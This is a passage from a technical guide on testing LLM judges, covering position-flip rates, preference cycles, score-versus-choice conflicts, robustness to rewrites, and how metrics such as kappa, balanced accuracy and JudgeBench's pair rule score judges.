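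Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling, so that the judge gives the same output every time, makes it less accurate. The evidence is weak, because the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the standard deviation between single runs. A clearer disadvantage is that repeated votes would all be identical, so the tester loses the 1 to 2.5 points that a majority vote of three would have added.

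## Swapping the order and other changes that should not alter a verdict

To check whether a judge prefers whichever response comes first, testers swap the order of the responses and see whether the verdict changes. They find similar errors by changing other things that should make no difference. Repeated runs and majority votes cannot reveal these errors.

### The order-swap test

In the puzzle about Ines and Omar, one response correctly answers "No" and the other answers "Yes". An order-swap test on this pair has three steps:

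1. The tester shows the judge the "No" response first and the "Yes" response second, and records its choice.
2. The tester swaps the two responses, leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, and runs the judge again.
3. The tester translates both choices from slots into responses and compares them.

The translation matters because a judge that answers "A" both times has picked two different responses. This is a position flip, and the flip rate is the share of pairs where this happens.

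Some verdicts can change even without the swap, so the tester should also repeat the original order as a control. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) did this with four small open judges on 100 JudgeBench pairs, with sampling off. Repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the responses changed 19 to 47 per judge, so the swap caused all of these changes.

### What a flip implies about accuracy

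When two open-ended responses are equally good, a judge that has to choose one may flip without doing any harm. Pairs like JudgeBench's, with exactly one right response, rule this out. Each of these pairs has four possible outcomes:

| Choices in the two orders | Result | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Right response both times | stable | 2 of 2 |
| Wrong response both times | stable | 0 of 2 |
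| First slot both times | flip | 1 of 2 |
| Second slot both times | flip | 1 of 2 |

On every flipped pair, one verdict is right and the other is wrong. If f is the flip rate and s is the accuracy on stable pairs, the judge's accuracy averaged over both orders is

a = s(1 − f) + f/2.

Since s lies between 0 and 1, a lies between f/2 and 1 − f/2. For example, a judge that flips on 40% of pairs can be right at most 80% of the time.

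The limit applies to the average over both orders. If each pair were shown in only one order and the correct response always came first, a judge that always picks the first response would score 100%. JudgeBench therefore scores each pair using the verdicts from both orders.

If the judge can also call a tie, it is wrong whenever it does so on these pairs. Let d be the share of pairs on which the two verdicts differ, including those with a tie in only one order, and let t be the share with a tie in both. Accuracy is then at most 1 − d/2 − t.

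A low flip rate does not guarantee high accuracy. When the flip rate f is 0, the formula allows any accuracy from 0 to 100%. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer response never flips, but it would be right on only about half of JudgeBench's pairs.

Judges can also fall well short of the accuracy limit set by their flip rate. On 534 JudgeBench pairs, the four judges in the study by Shaik and colleagues had flip rates of 32% to 50%. When their verdicts did not flip, they were right only 60% to 69% of the time. Qwen3-4B had the lowest flip rate, which allows an accuracy of up to 84%, but its accuracy works out to between 57% and 63%.

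### Flip rates of 17 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 for *Reliability without Validity*. Their joint analysis of consistency and bias covers 16 of them, although the detailed results list 17. Each of these judges evaluated the pairs in MT-Bench and JudgeBench in both orders, three to five times, at temperature 0 and with caching off. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning where they could, with exceptions such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept a budget of only 128 tokens. The results may therefore not hold for judges that reason before giving a verdict.

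Judges were less stable on the harder benchmark. Mean test-retest reliability fell from 0.943 on MT-Bench to 0.911 on JudgeBench, and the median flip rate rose from 0.09 to 0.17. The table shows seven of the judges, with the accuracy limit implied by each flip rate.

| Judge | Test-retest, JudgeBench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Accuracy limit, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
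| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.878 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.892 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 87% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 81% |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of all 17 judges on JudgeBench and the second-highest flip rate. Norman and colleagues call this combination the "consistency–bias paradox". On MT-Bench, eight judges had a reliability above 0.95, and two of those, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a position bias above 0.10.

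The paper describes test-retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha, but the values fit the percentage of repeated runs that agree. If so, a tester can compare them directly with the flip rates. Qwen's verdict changed on about 2% of JudgeBench pairs when the order stayed the same and on 37% when it was reversed, so nearly all of its flips come from reversing the order. For MiniMax M2.7 on MT-Bench, the figures are 11% and 18%, so more than half of its flips may be variation between runs.

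### A minimum validation protocol

Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before anyone relies on a judge:

1. Report a statistic corrected for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, next to the plain rate of agreement with the labels.
2. Run every pair in both orders and report the position bias, which is the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts won by the first slot.
3. Measure test-retest reliability over at least three runs at temperature 0, with caching off.
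4. Use at least two benchmarks, one labelled with preferences and one with correctness, because judges can rank very differently on the two.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The second check can miss a judge that flips often. When the judge has to choose, a stable pair adds one win for each slot, so only flips can create a bias. If F₁ is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot both times and F₂ is the share on which it picks the second slot both times, then

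position bias = |F₁ − F₂| / 2.

A judge with F₁ = F₂ = 10% flips on a fifth of all pairs but has no position bias. GPT-5.4-mini is close to this on MT-Bench, with a bias of 0.013 and a flip rate of 13.7%. Testers should therefore report the flip rate as well as the bias. The threshold in the last check is also generous, because a bias of 0.10 requires a flip rate of at least 20%, which limits accuracy to 90%.

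The published biases do not quite fit this formula, under which a bias can't exceed half the flip rate. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B has a bias of 0.192 and a flip rate of 0.189. Ties could explain this, because they lower the first slot's share of wins without favouring the second. The published figures may also be the difference between the two slots' shares, which is twice the bias given by the formula. The flip rates are safer evidence of Qwen's bias.

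Running both orders doubles the number of verdicts. To avoid this, Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the judge's internal activations just before its first verdict to predict whether swapping the order would flip that verdict. Given one pair that flips and one that doesn't, the classifier rated the flipping pair as more likely to flip 85% of the time for Qwen3-8B, but only 62% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B. It also requires access to the judge's activations, which commercial providers don't offer.

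### Prompt layout and ties

A judge's preferred slot can depend on the layout of the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. All summaries of an article were nearly the same length. When the judges had to choose one summary, they changed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs after the order was swapped.

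When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first slot both times on 52% of pairs and the second slot both times on 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. A tester therefore can't assume that a judge's position bias with one prompt will be the same with another.

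With a simple prompt, letting the judge call a tie increased disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight combinations. The tie option worked better when the judge considered criteria such as fluency one at a time and wrote an analysis of both summaries first. This reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging each criterion without a tie option or an analysis.

Much of the improvement came from judges declining to choose. They called a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of cases and named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. A tie may be reasonable for two similar summaries, but it would be an error if exactly one response were right.

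### Preferences that form cycles

A judge whose verdict on each pair never changes can still contradict itself across three responses by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the responses have any true ranking, at least one of these verdicts must be wrong. A tester can therefore detect the error without an answer key, but needs the key to tell which verdict is wrong.

If one of the three responses is right and two are wrong, the right one should win both of its comparisons. In a cycle, every response wins once and loses once, so exactly one of those two verdicts is wrong. If two responses are right and one is wrong, the wrong one should lose both of its comparisons, so again exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. If all three are right or all three are wrong, the answer key doesn't determine which response should win any of the comparisons.

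*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are common when the options are nearly equal. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Zarei and colleagues looked only at sets of three summaries where the judge picked the same winner in both orders for every pair. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. The last two studies used different materials and counted differently, but the 1.7% figure suggests that cycles are rare once a tester removes order flips.

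*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Sage, a test of this kind that has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, giving 19,500 verdicts in total, and may call a tie. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six.

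Sage has two metrics. Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of the 15 pairs on which the two orders give different results. Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. With three answers (six verdicts), a judge that always picks the first slot has an IPI of 1 and a TOV of 3, because one verdict must change for each pair. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both orders has an IPI of 0 and a TOV of 2, because one of these preferences must be reversed in both orders.

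If a true ranking exists, correcting every wrong verdict would make the set consistent, so the number of errors must be at least the TOV. Dividing the TOV by 30 gives the minimum error rates in the last column.

| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, hard | 15 × IPI, hard | Minimum error rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 4.08 | 3.75 | 14% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 6.70 | 6.54 | 22% |
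| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.279 | 0.464 | 7.69 | 6.96 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 8.87 | 8.60 | 30% |

TOV mostly counts disagreements between the two orders, although Feng and colleagues present it as a measure of global logic. Each unstable pair requires at least one change, so TOV can't be lower than 15 × IPI. That minimum makes up at least about 89% of TOV for all 13 judges in the study, on both the easy and hard versions. TOV therefore adds little to an order-swap test.

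The researchers suspected that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. When they had the judge write one set of criteria per question and use it for every pair, IPI fell by 16% and TOV by 11%.

They also tested 20 graduate-level annotators on 50 questions and found an IPI of 0.332 on the hard version, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. They take this as evidence that human judgment is unstable. But different people judged the two orders, so the figure includes disagreement between people and can't be compared directly with a single model's inconsistency.

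The best evidence for testing judges without an answer key is that Sage's scores correlate with error rates on labelled benchmarks. Across the 13 judges, IPI had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on questions from RewardBench 2 and 0.80 with the error rate on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse response looks more appealing. The correlations for TOV were almost as high, at 0.88 and 0.79. A developer who has no labels could reasonably use Sage to drop the weakest candidates.

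These correlations don't show how accurate any one judge is. The 13 judges range from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. The estimate is also imprecise because there are so few judges. A standard 95% interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.45 to 0.94. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would get a perfect score on both metrics. If developers trained judges to do well on Sage, the correlation might no longer hold.

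### Scores that contradict choices

A judge can score response X above response Y when it grades them separately, but pick Y when it compares them directly. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the conflict ratio. A pair counts as a conflict if the response with the higher score fails to win the comparison, or if the scores are equal but one response wins. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the results differed.

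With scores from 1 to 5, the conflict ratio was 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama 3.2 3B. Not all of these conflicts are real contradictions. A judge might consider two responses worth 3.6 and 4.4, score both as 4, and then correctly prefer the second. If a judge's preference flips when the order of the responses is swapped, the researchers record a tie, which can also create a conflict.

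To fix coarse scores, they have the judge grade on a 100-point scale, average all possible grades weighted by the judge's probability for each, and convert the result back to the original scale. For example, on a five-point scale, a response with a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 would score 4.4, while one with a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3 would score 3.6, although 4 is the most likely grade for both. This method lowered the conflict ratio to 15% for Llama 3.1 70B and 23% for GPT-4o.

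To compare two responses, Wang and colleagues add the probabilities of each outcome over both orders and choose the outcome with the highest total. They count a set of four responses as inconsistent if it contains a cycle, or if A ties with B and B ties with C but A does not tie with C. The share of inconsistent sets fell from 7.2% to 1.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 11.7% to 2.8% for GPT-4o.

Most of the original inconsistencies involved ties, and inconsistencies of this kind are not always mistakes. Suppose a judge calls a tie whenever two responses differ by less than half a point. Responses worth 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8 would then produce two ties and one win, even if the judge scored all three correctly.

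Accuracy improved much less than consistency. Agreement with the human-checked labels rose from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o. Some of this gain comes simply from having fewer ties. A tie counts as wrong when one answer is labelled better, so even breaking those ties at random would make about half of them right.

Finding a conflict requires no answer key, but the conflict alone doesn't show whether the score or the choice was wrong. If exactly one response is right and the two methods favour different responses, the key shows which method was wrong. The limit from the order-swap test also applies here, with the share of such conflicts in place of the flip rate. Without a key, the test misses any mistake that both methods share, such as a preference for confident but wrong answers.

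Sage makes a similar comparison, averaging two scores for each answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores and choices agreed on 69% of the easy pairs but only 33% of the hard ones. GPT-5 Chat had the highest agreement on the hard pairs, at 42%. Tied scores may explain part of the drop, since the answers in hard pairs are close in quality.

### Changes of format, wording and length

The *Judge Reliability Harness*, free software released by the research organisation RAND in February 2026, rewrites responses to test a judge. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe tests that add blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, paraphrase the text, or make it longer or shorter without changing its content. Another test repeats the original unchanged. The verdict should stay the same in all of these tests.

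The harness also includes a test in which the verdict should change. A model rewrites the response so that it clearly breaks the grading rules or deserves the opposite label. This test is important because a judge that calls everything "correct" would pass all the others.

The researchers tried four judges on several benchmarks, with about ten original items per test. The table shows average scores for three benchmarks: FORTRESS, which tests for dangerous misuse; HarmBench, which tests for harmful content; and Persuade, a set of student essays graded from 1 to 6.

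| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original repeated | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Three format changes | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Label reversed | 50% | 63% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that format changes do more damage than wording changes. Their scores measure how often a verdict matched the expected label, not how often a rewrite changed the verdict. If a judge gives the same wrong grade with and without an extra blank line, it fails the format test even though the blank line had no effect.

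On Persuade, judges scored only 38% on unchanged essays, so their low scores after format changes mostly reflect difficulty grading the essays. On FORTRESS, judges scored lower after paraphrasing than after any format change. Each test has about ten items, so one verdict can move a judge's score by about ten percentage points.

The way Dev and colleagues score the harness requires labels. A tester without labels could compare the verdicts before and after each rewrite, which would measure stability more directly. But this comparison would miss errors that persist after the rewrite, and it wouldn't show whether a changed verdict had become better or worse.

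*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) measured whether verdicts changed and whether they were correct. The judges checked whether a response met each of several requirements, which human annotators had labelled "yes", "partial" or "no". The annotators also checked 282 rewritten responses and kept the 201 that preserved every label. Rewriting the response changed 4% to 8% of verdicts, and rearranging or reformatting the judge's prompt changed 3% to 11%.

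When these changes affected correctness, they often corrected about as many verdicts as they made wrong. A judge can therefore be unstable without losing accuracy overall. It can also become less stable as it becomes more accurate. With reasoning turned on, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 84.8%, but the share of verdicts that changed after a rewrite rose from 4.5% to 7.2%.

A judge can also be stable without assessing the answers at all. If it said "yes" to every requirement, it would never change a verdict, and it would match 85% of the labels. Eight of the 11 judge configurations that Lee and colleagues tested matched fewer.

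## Scoring verdicts against the answer key

A position flip or a cycle proves that at least one verdict is wrong, but counting the wrong verdicts requires an answer key. Testers then summarize the results in one or two numbers, and their choice of measure matters because the same judge can look excellent on one and useless on another.

### One hundred verdicts on single responses

Suppose two judges each label the same 100 responses "correct" or "incorrect", and 90 match the key. Judge P labels all 100 correct. Judge Q accepts 81 of the 90 right responses and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones.

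| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right responses accepted | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong responses rejected | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 90% |
| Specificity | 0% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 |
| F₁ | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that agree with the key. Sensitivity, called t earlier, is the rate at which a judge accepts right responses, and specificity, called r, is the rate at which it rejects wrong ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

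Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that would arise by chance if the judge handed out the same number of each verdict at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Judge P labels 100% of the answers "correct", and 90% are correct according to the key, so pₑ = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. This equals P's accuracy, so kappa is 0. Judge Q labels 83% of the answers "correct", so pₑ = 0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.1 = 0.764 and κ = (0.89 − 0.764) / 0.236 = 0.53.

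P scores higher than Q on accuracy, although it never catches a mistake. It also scores higher on F₁, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the right responses accepted, FP the wrong ones accepted and FN the right ones rejected. The formula leaves out the wrong responses that the judge rejects, and only Q rejects any. If the tester computes F₁ for detecting incorrect responses instead, P gets 0 and Q gets 0.59.

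### Balanced accuracy or kappa?

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for balanced accuracy from the way developers use judges. A developer often wants to know how frequently each of several models gives a right (or a forbidden) response, and which model does so more. If a model's true rate is x, a judge with sensitivity t and specificity r will report

y = tx + (1 − r)(1 − x).

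A true difference Δx between two models therefore appears in the judge's scores as (t + r − 1)Δx. The factor t + r − 1 is Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so both measures rank judges the same way. Judge Q has J = 0.7, so it reports a ten-point gap as seven points. Judge P has J = 0 and reports 100% for every model.

Collot and colleagues reject kappa for scoring verdicts against an answer key. They call chance correction "irrelevant when the ground truth is known" and object that kappa changes with the mix of right and wrong responses. For example, Q's balanced accuracy is 85% on any mix, but its kappa falls from 0.70 when half of the responses are right to 0.53 when 90% are and 0.12 when 99% are.

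Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy can still lead to the wrong choice, because balanced accuracy ignores how much a judge's counts vary from sample to sample. In one of the paper's cases, the behaviour of interest occurs in 20% of 1,000 responses. The first judge finds 25% of the cases and wrongly flags 2.5% of the other responses. The second finds 20% and raises no false alarms. Collot and colleagues prefer the first, whose J is 0.225 against 0.20, but its false alarms make its counts vary more. The number of responses needed to detect a given difference between two models is proportional to y(1 − y)/J², which is 1.29 for the first judge and 0.96 for the second when both models are near the 20% rate. The second judge would need about a quarter fewer responses to tell the models apart, so it is the better choice here.

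The paper also includes a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, in which balanced accuracy picked the best of three judges 75.2% of the time and plain accuracy did so 67.5% of the time. The simulated judges had sensitivities and false-alarm rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so about half of them were worse than guessing. Real candidates are rarely that bad, and the margin between the two metrics could be quite different for them. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately is safer than reporting any single number.

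Pairs are simpler. If the right response is in the first slot half of the time, pₑ is 1/2 however the judge divides its choices between the slots, and

κ = 2a − 1,

where a is accuracy. Kappa then adds nothing to accuracy except a different scale, on which 85% becomes 0.70.

### JudgeBench's rule for a pair

Tan and colleagues combine a judge's verdicts from the two orders of each pair as follows:

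| Two verdicts on a pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Right response both times | counts |
| Right response once, tie once | counts |
| Right response once, wrong response once | does not count |
| Tie both times | does not count |
| Wrong response at least once, right response never | does not count |

The stated reason for giving no credit to contradictory verdicts is that the judge is "either guessing or unable to reliably distinguish between responses". That is fair, but it changes the score a judge gets by guessing. A judge that flips a coin for every verdict picks the right response both times with probability 1/2 × 1/2, so it scores 25%. A judge that always picks the first slot contradicts itself on every pair and scores 0. To score 50% by guessing, a judge has to pick one response at random and stick to it when the order changes.

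These are all cases of one formula. If a judge that can't call ties flips on a share f of the pairs, pure guessing on the rest earns

(1 − f)/2.

Allowing ties slightly raises the score of a judge that guesses at random. Tan and colleagues ran most models with a prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, which lets the judge give a strong or slight preference for either response, or call a tie. A judge that picked one of these five verdicts at random would be right with probability 0.4 and tie with probability 0.2 in each order, so it would score 0.4² + 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 32%.

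### "Random guessing" reconsidered

With a simple prompt that asks only for a label, GPT-4o scored 50.9%. Tan and colleagues call this no better than random guessing and place most of the specially trained judges well below the random baseline. Both comparisons assume a 50% baseline, which applies only to a guesser that always picks the same response when the order of the pair is swapped.

For one group of judges, the paper gives the flip rates needed to check this. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter judge, which cannot declare ties, scored 53.4% and gave inconsistent verdicts on 18.9% of pairs. A guesser that flipped as often would score 40.6%. On the 284 pairs where the Skywork judge was consistent, it was right 187 times, or 66%. JudgeLM-7B was inconsistent on 60% of pairs. It scored 25.1%, which is well below 50% but above the roughly 20% that a guesser with the same flip rate would score.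 Its main fault was inconsistency, and there is no sign that it preferred wrong responses.

Ties also lowered PandaLM's score. It called a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts and scored 13.1%. Mistral-7B with the simple prompt came closest to always picking the first response. It chose response A in 624 of 700 verdicts and scored 7.4%, or 26 pairs.

The rule also puts judges at a disadvantage against reward models, which score each response separately and so can't change their preference when the order is swapped. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 64.3%, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two are comparable. But if a judge never declares a tie, its average accuracy over single verdicts is its JudgeBench score plus half the share of pairs on which its verdict flips. If Claude flipped on any pairs, its single verdicts were probably right more often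 than the reward model's.

GPT-4o judged clearly better than chance in 2024, though that doesn't make it a good judge. A tester who wants to know why a score is low should report the flip rate next to it.

### How much of a score is luck

If a judge gets a share p of n pairs right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction.

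| Score | Pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 56.6% | 350 | 2.6 points |
| 80.9% | 350 | 2.1 points |
| 96.4% | 350 | 1.0 point |
| 59.5% | 42 (coding) | 7.6 points |

GPT-4o scored 56.6% on the full set with the Arena-Hard prompt, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 56.9%, a difference of one pair. In the coding category, each pair counts for 2.4 points, and GPT-4o's 59.5% is compatible with a true score from about 45% to 74%.

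OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its high setting, got all 42 coding pairs right. The formula gives a standard error of zero for a perfect score, which is too small. A judge with a true accuracy of 93% would get all 42 right about one time in twenty, so the result rules out a true accuracy of 85% but not 95%.

Two judges can be compared more precisely when they see the same pairs, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong give no evidence about which is better. At its high setting o3-mini got 283 pairs right, and at its medium setting 268. If the scores came from separate sets of pairs, the standard error of the 4.3-point difference would be 3.1 points. With the same pairs, if only the high setting was right on 30 and only the medium setting on 15, the standard error would be about √45/350, or 1.9 points, and the difference would be much harder to attribute to chance. Tan and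 colleagues publish only totals, so a reader can't do this calculation with the real counts. These standard errors also don't account for mistakes in the key, which more pairs would not average out.

### From 57% to the nineties

JudgeBench was hard when it came out. The best judge in the original paper, o3-mini (high), scored 80.9%. In March and April 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes measured 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Reliability without Validity*.

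*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies why judges prefer different responses, using pairs from 17 sources, including JudgeBench. Its JudgeBench scores for 21 open models, published in September, come from 154 held-out pairs. These were drawn from 617 pairs that apparently combine the set written by GPT-4o with the one written by Claude.

| Judge | Score | Study | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
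| GPT-4o | 56.6% | Tan and colleagues | both orders must agree |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | Tan and colleagues | both orders must agree |
| o3-mini (high) | 80.9% | Tan and colleagues | both orders must agree |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | *Reliability without Validity* | one verdict, ties left out |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | *Reliability without Validity* | one verdict, ties left out |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | *Reliability without Validity* | one verdict, ties left out |
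| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | *Reliability without Validity* | one verdict, ties left out |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.2% | Cao and colleagues | one order, 154 pairs |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9% | Cao and colleagues | one order, 154 pairs |
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5% | Cao and colleagues | one order, 154 pairs |

The protocol has a large effect on scores. GPT-4o scored ten points higher when one verdict was enough, though the two rows may be for different versions of the model. GPT-4o-mini gained almost 18 points, from 50.0% to 67.6%. Flips account for nearly all of that gain, because a test with one order counts a judge as right on about half the pairs where it flips. Shaik and colleagues found that four small judges' verdicts in the original order were right on 47% to 51% of such pairs. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 38% of pairs in the 2026 study, and adding half of that to its old score of 50% gives a predicted score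 of 69%.

The stricter rule would lower the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the newest judges, by only about one point, because they flipped on only about 2% of pairs. GPT-5.4 flipped on 10.5% of pairs and would fall to about 76%, below o3-mini (high). But GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning off in the 2026 study, while o3-mini reasoned at length, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two models.

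Gemini's lead over Opus is also doubtful because Gemini has the higher accuracy but the lower kappa, 0.841 against 0.875. That can't happen if both measures cover the same verdicts on balanced pairs without ties, since kappa would then be twice the accuracy minus 1, or 0.93 for Gemini. The published figures are consistent if accuracy excludes the judge's own ties and kappa includes them. Gemini would then have called a tie, or given no usable verdict, on about 5% of pairs, and Opus on about 2%. If those count as errors, Gemini's accuracy is about 92% and Opus's about 94%.

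Cao and colleagues count an output without a readable verdict as wrong, so their scores err on the low side. With 154 pairs, a score near 93% has a standard error of two percentage points, and Kimi-K3 leads Qwen3.6-27B by four pairs, or 2.6 points. Model size explains little of the variation in scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.7 trillion parameters, scored 71.4%, ten points below a Qwen model with four billion. This may be partly because some models reasoned more than others before answering.

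The best judges now get more than 90% of JudgeBench pairs right, whereas GPT-4o got less than 60%. The benchmark can still separate weak judges from strong ones, but it has little room left to rank the strongest. At this level, a few errors in the answer key affect scores as much as a few wrong verdicts.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran all 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The table gives kappa for seven of the judges, with each judge's rank among all 21 in brackets.

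| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 (15) | 0.653 (7) | 0.873 (6) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
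| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |
| Range, all 21 | 0.376–0.511 | 0.271–0.875 | 0.616–0.898 |

The spread on JudgeBench is 4.5 times the spread on MT-Bench. Eleven judges change rank by at least four places between at least one pair of benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B ranks 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues conclude that a judge's rank on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank on another.

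Much of the movement in rank comes from noise on MT-Bench. The kappas of neighbouring judges there differ by 0.007 on average, while the standard error of a single kappa is about 0.015 even if all 2,391 comparisons are independent. They aren't, because they come from only 80 questions. MiniMax M2.7, in 17th place, is only 0.021 behind GPT-4o in eighth, so we can learn little about MT-Bench from its climb to fifth on JudgeBench. Llama's fall is far too large to be luck. Its kappa was slightly higher than Haiku's on MT-Bench but is 0.37 lower on JudgeBench.

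Rank correlations are more informative than the largest jumps in rank. JudgeBench and RewardBench, where every pair has one designated winner, order the judges in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.89 calculated from the published ranks. The correlation between either of them and MT-Bench, which uses human preferences and includes ties, is only about 0.50.

### Does 85% agreement mean a kappa of 0.48?

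The first finding of the 2026 study is that every judge's kappa on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points below its rate of agreement with the human labels. The study calls this "kappa deflation" and attributes it to chance agreement, which it puts at about one third for the three labels (first response, second response, tie). According to the study, a judge with a reported agreement of 85% has a kappa of about 0.48.

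The arithmetic is wrong. With pₒ = 0.85 and pₑ = 1/3, kappa is (0.85 − 0.333)/0.667, or 0.77. A kappa of 0.48 at the same chance level would require agreement of about 65%.

The agreement rate leaves out comparisons that the human labelled a tie, and kappa appears to include them, which would explain the gap between the two. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people, also leaving out ties. When they counted ties, agreement on the first turn of the conversations was only 66%, with 33% expected by chance. That gives a kappa of 0.49, almost exactly the figure in the claim.

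A simple calculation shows that ties are enough to explain the gap. In the MT-Bench sample that Cao and colleagues used, 900 of 4,000 comparisons, or 22.5%, were ties. Suppose that a judge never calls a tie and matches the label on 85% of the remaining comparisons. Its overall agreement is 0.775 × 0.85 = 0.66, chance agreement is 0.39, and kappa is 0.44. The same calculation gives kappas of 0.43 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.36 for GPT-5.4-mini, close to the published 0.44 and 0.38. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a kappa of 0.51, above the predicted 0.44, presumably because it calls some ties correctly.

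If there were no ties, 85% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.70. The chance correction therefore explains about 15 of the 37 points between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48, and ties explain about 22. A judge that never calls a tie could match every non-tie label on MT-Bench and still have a kappa of no more than 0.63.

The study also wrongly explains the smaller gaps on the other two benchmarks by saying that balanced labels raise the agreement expected by chance. Balanced labels lower it. Judge P's chance agreement reached 90% because the split was 90 to 10. On balanced pairs without ties, the gap between accuracy and kappa for a judge with accuracy a is a − (2a − 1) = 1 − a, which is the judge's error rate. RewardBench comes close to this pattern. Qwen 3 8B is wrong on 17% of its pairs and has a gap of 21 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 is wrong on 6% and has a gap of 6.

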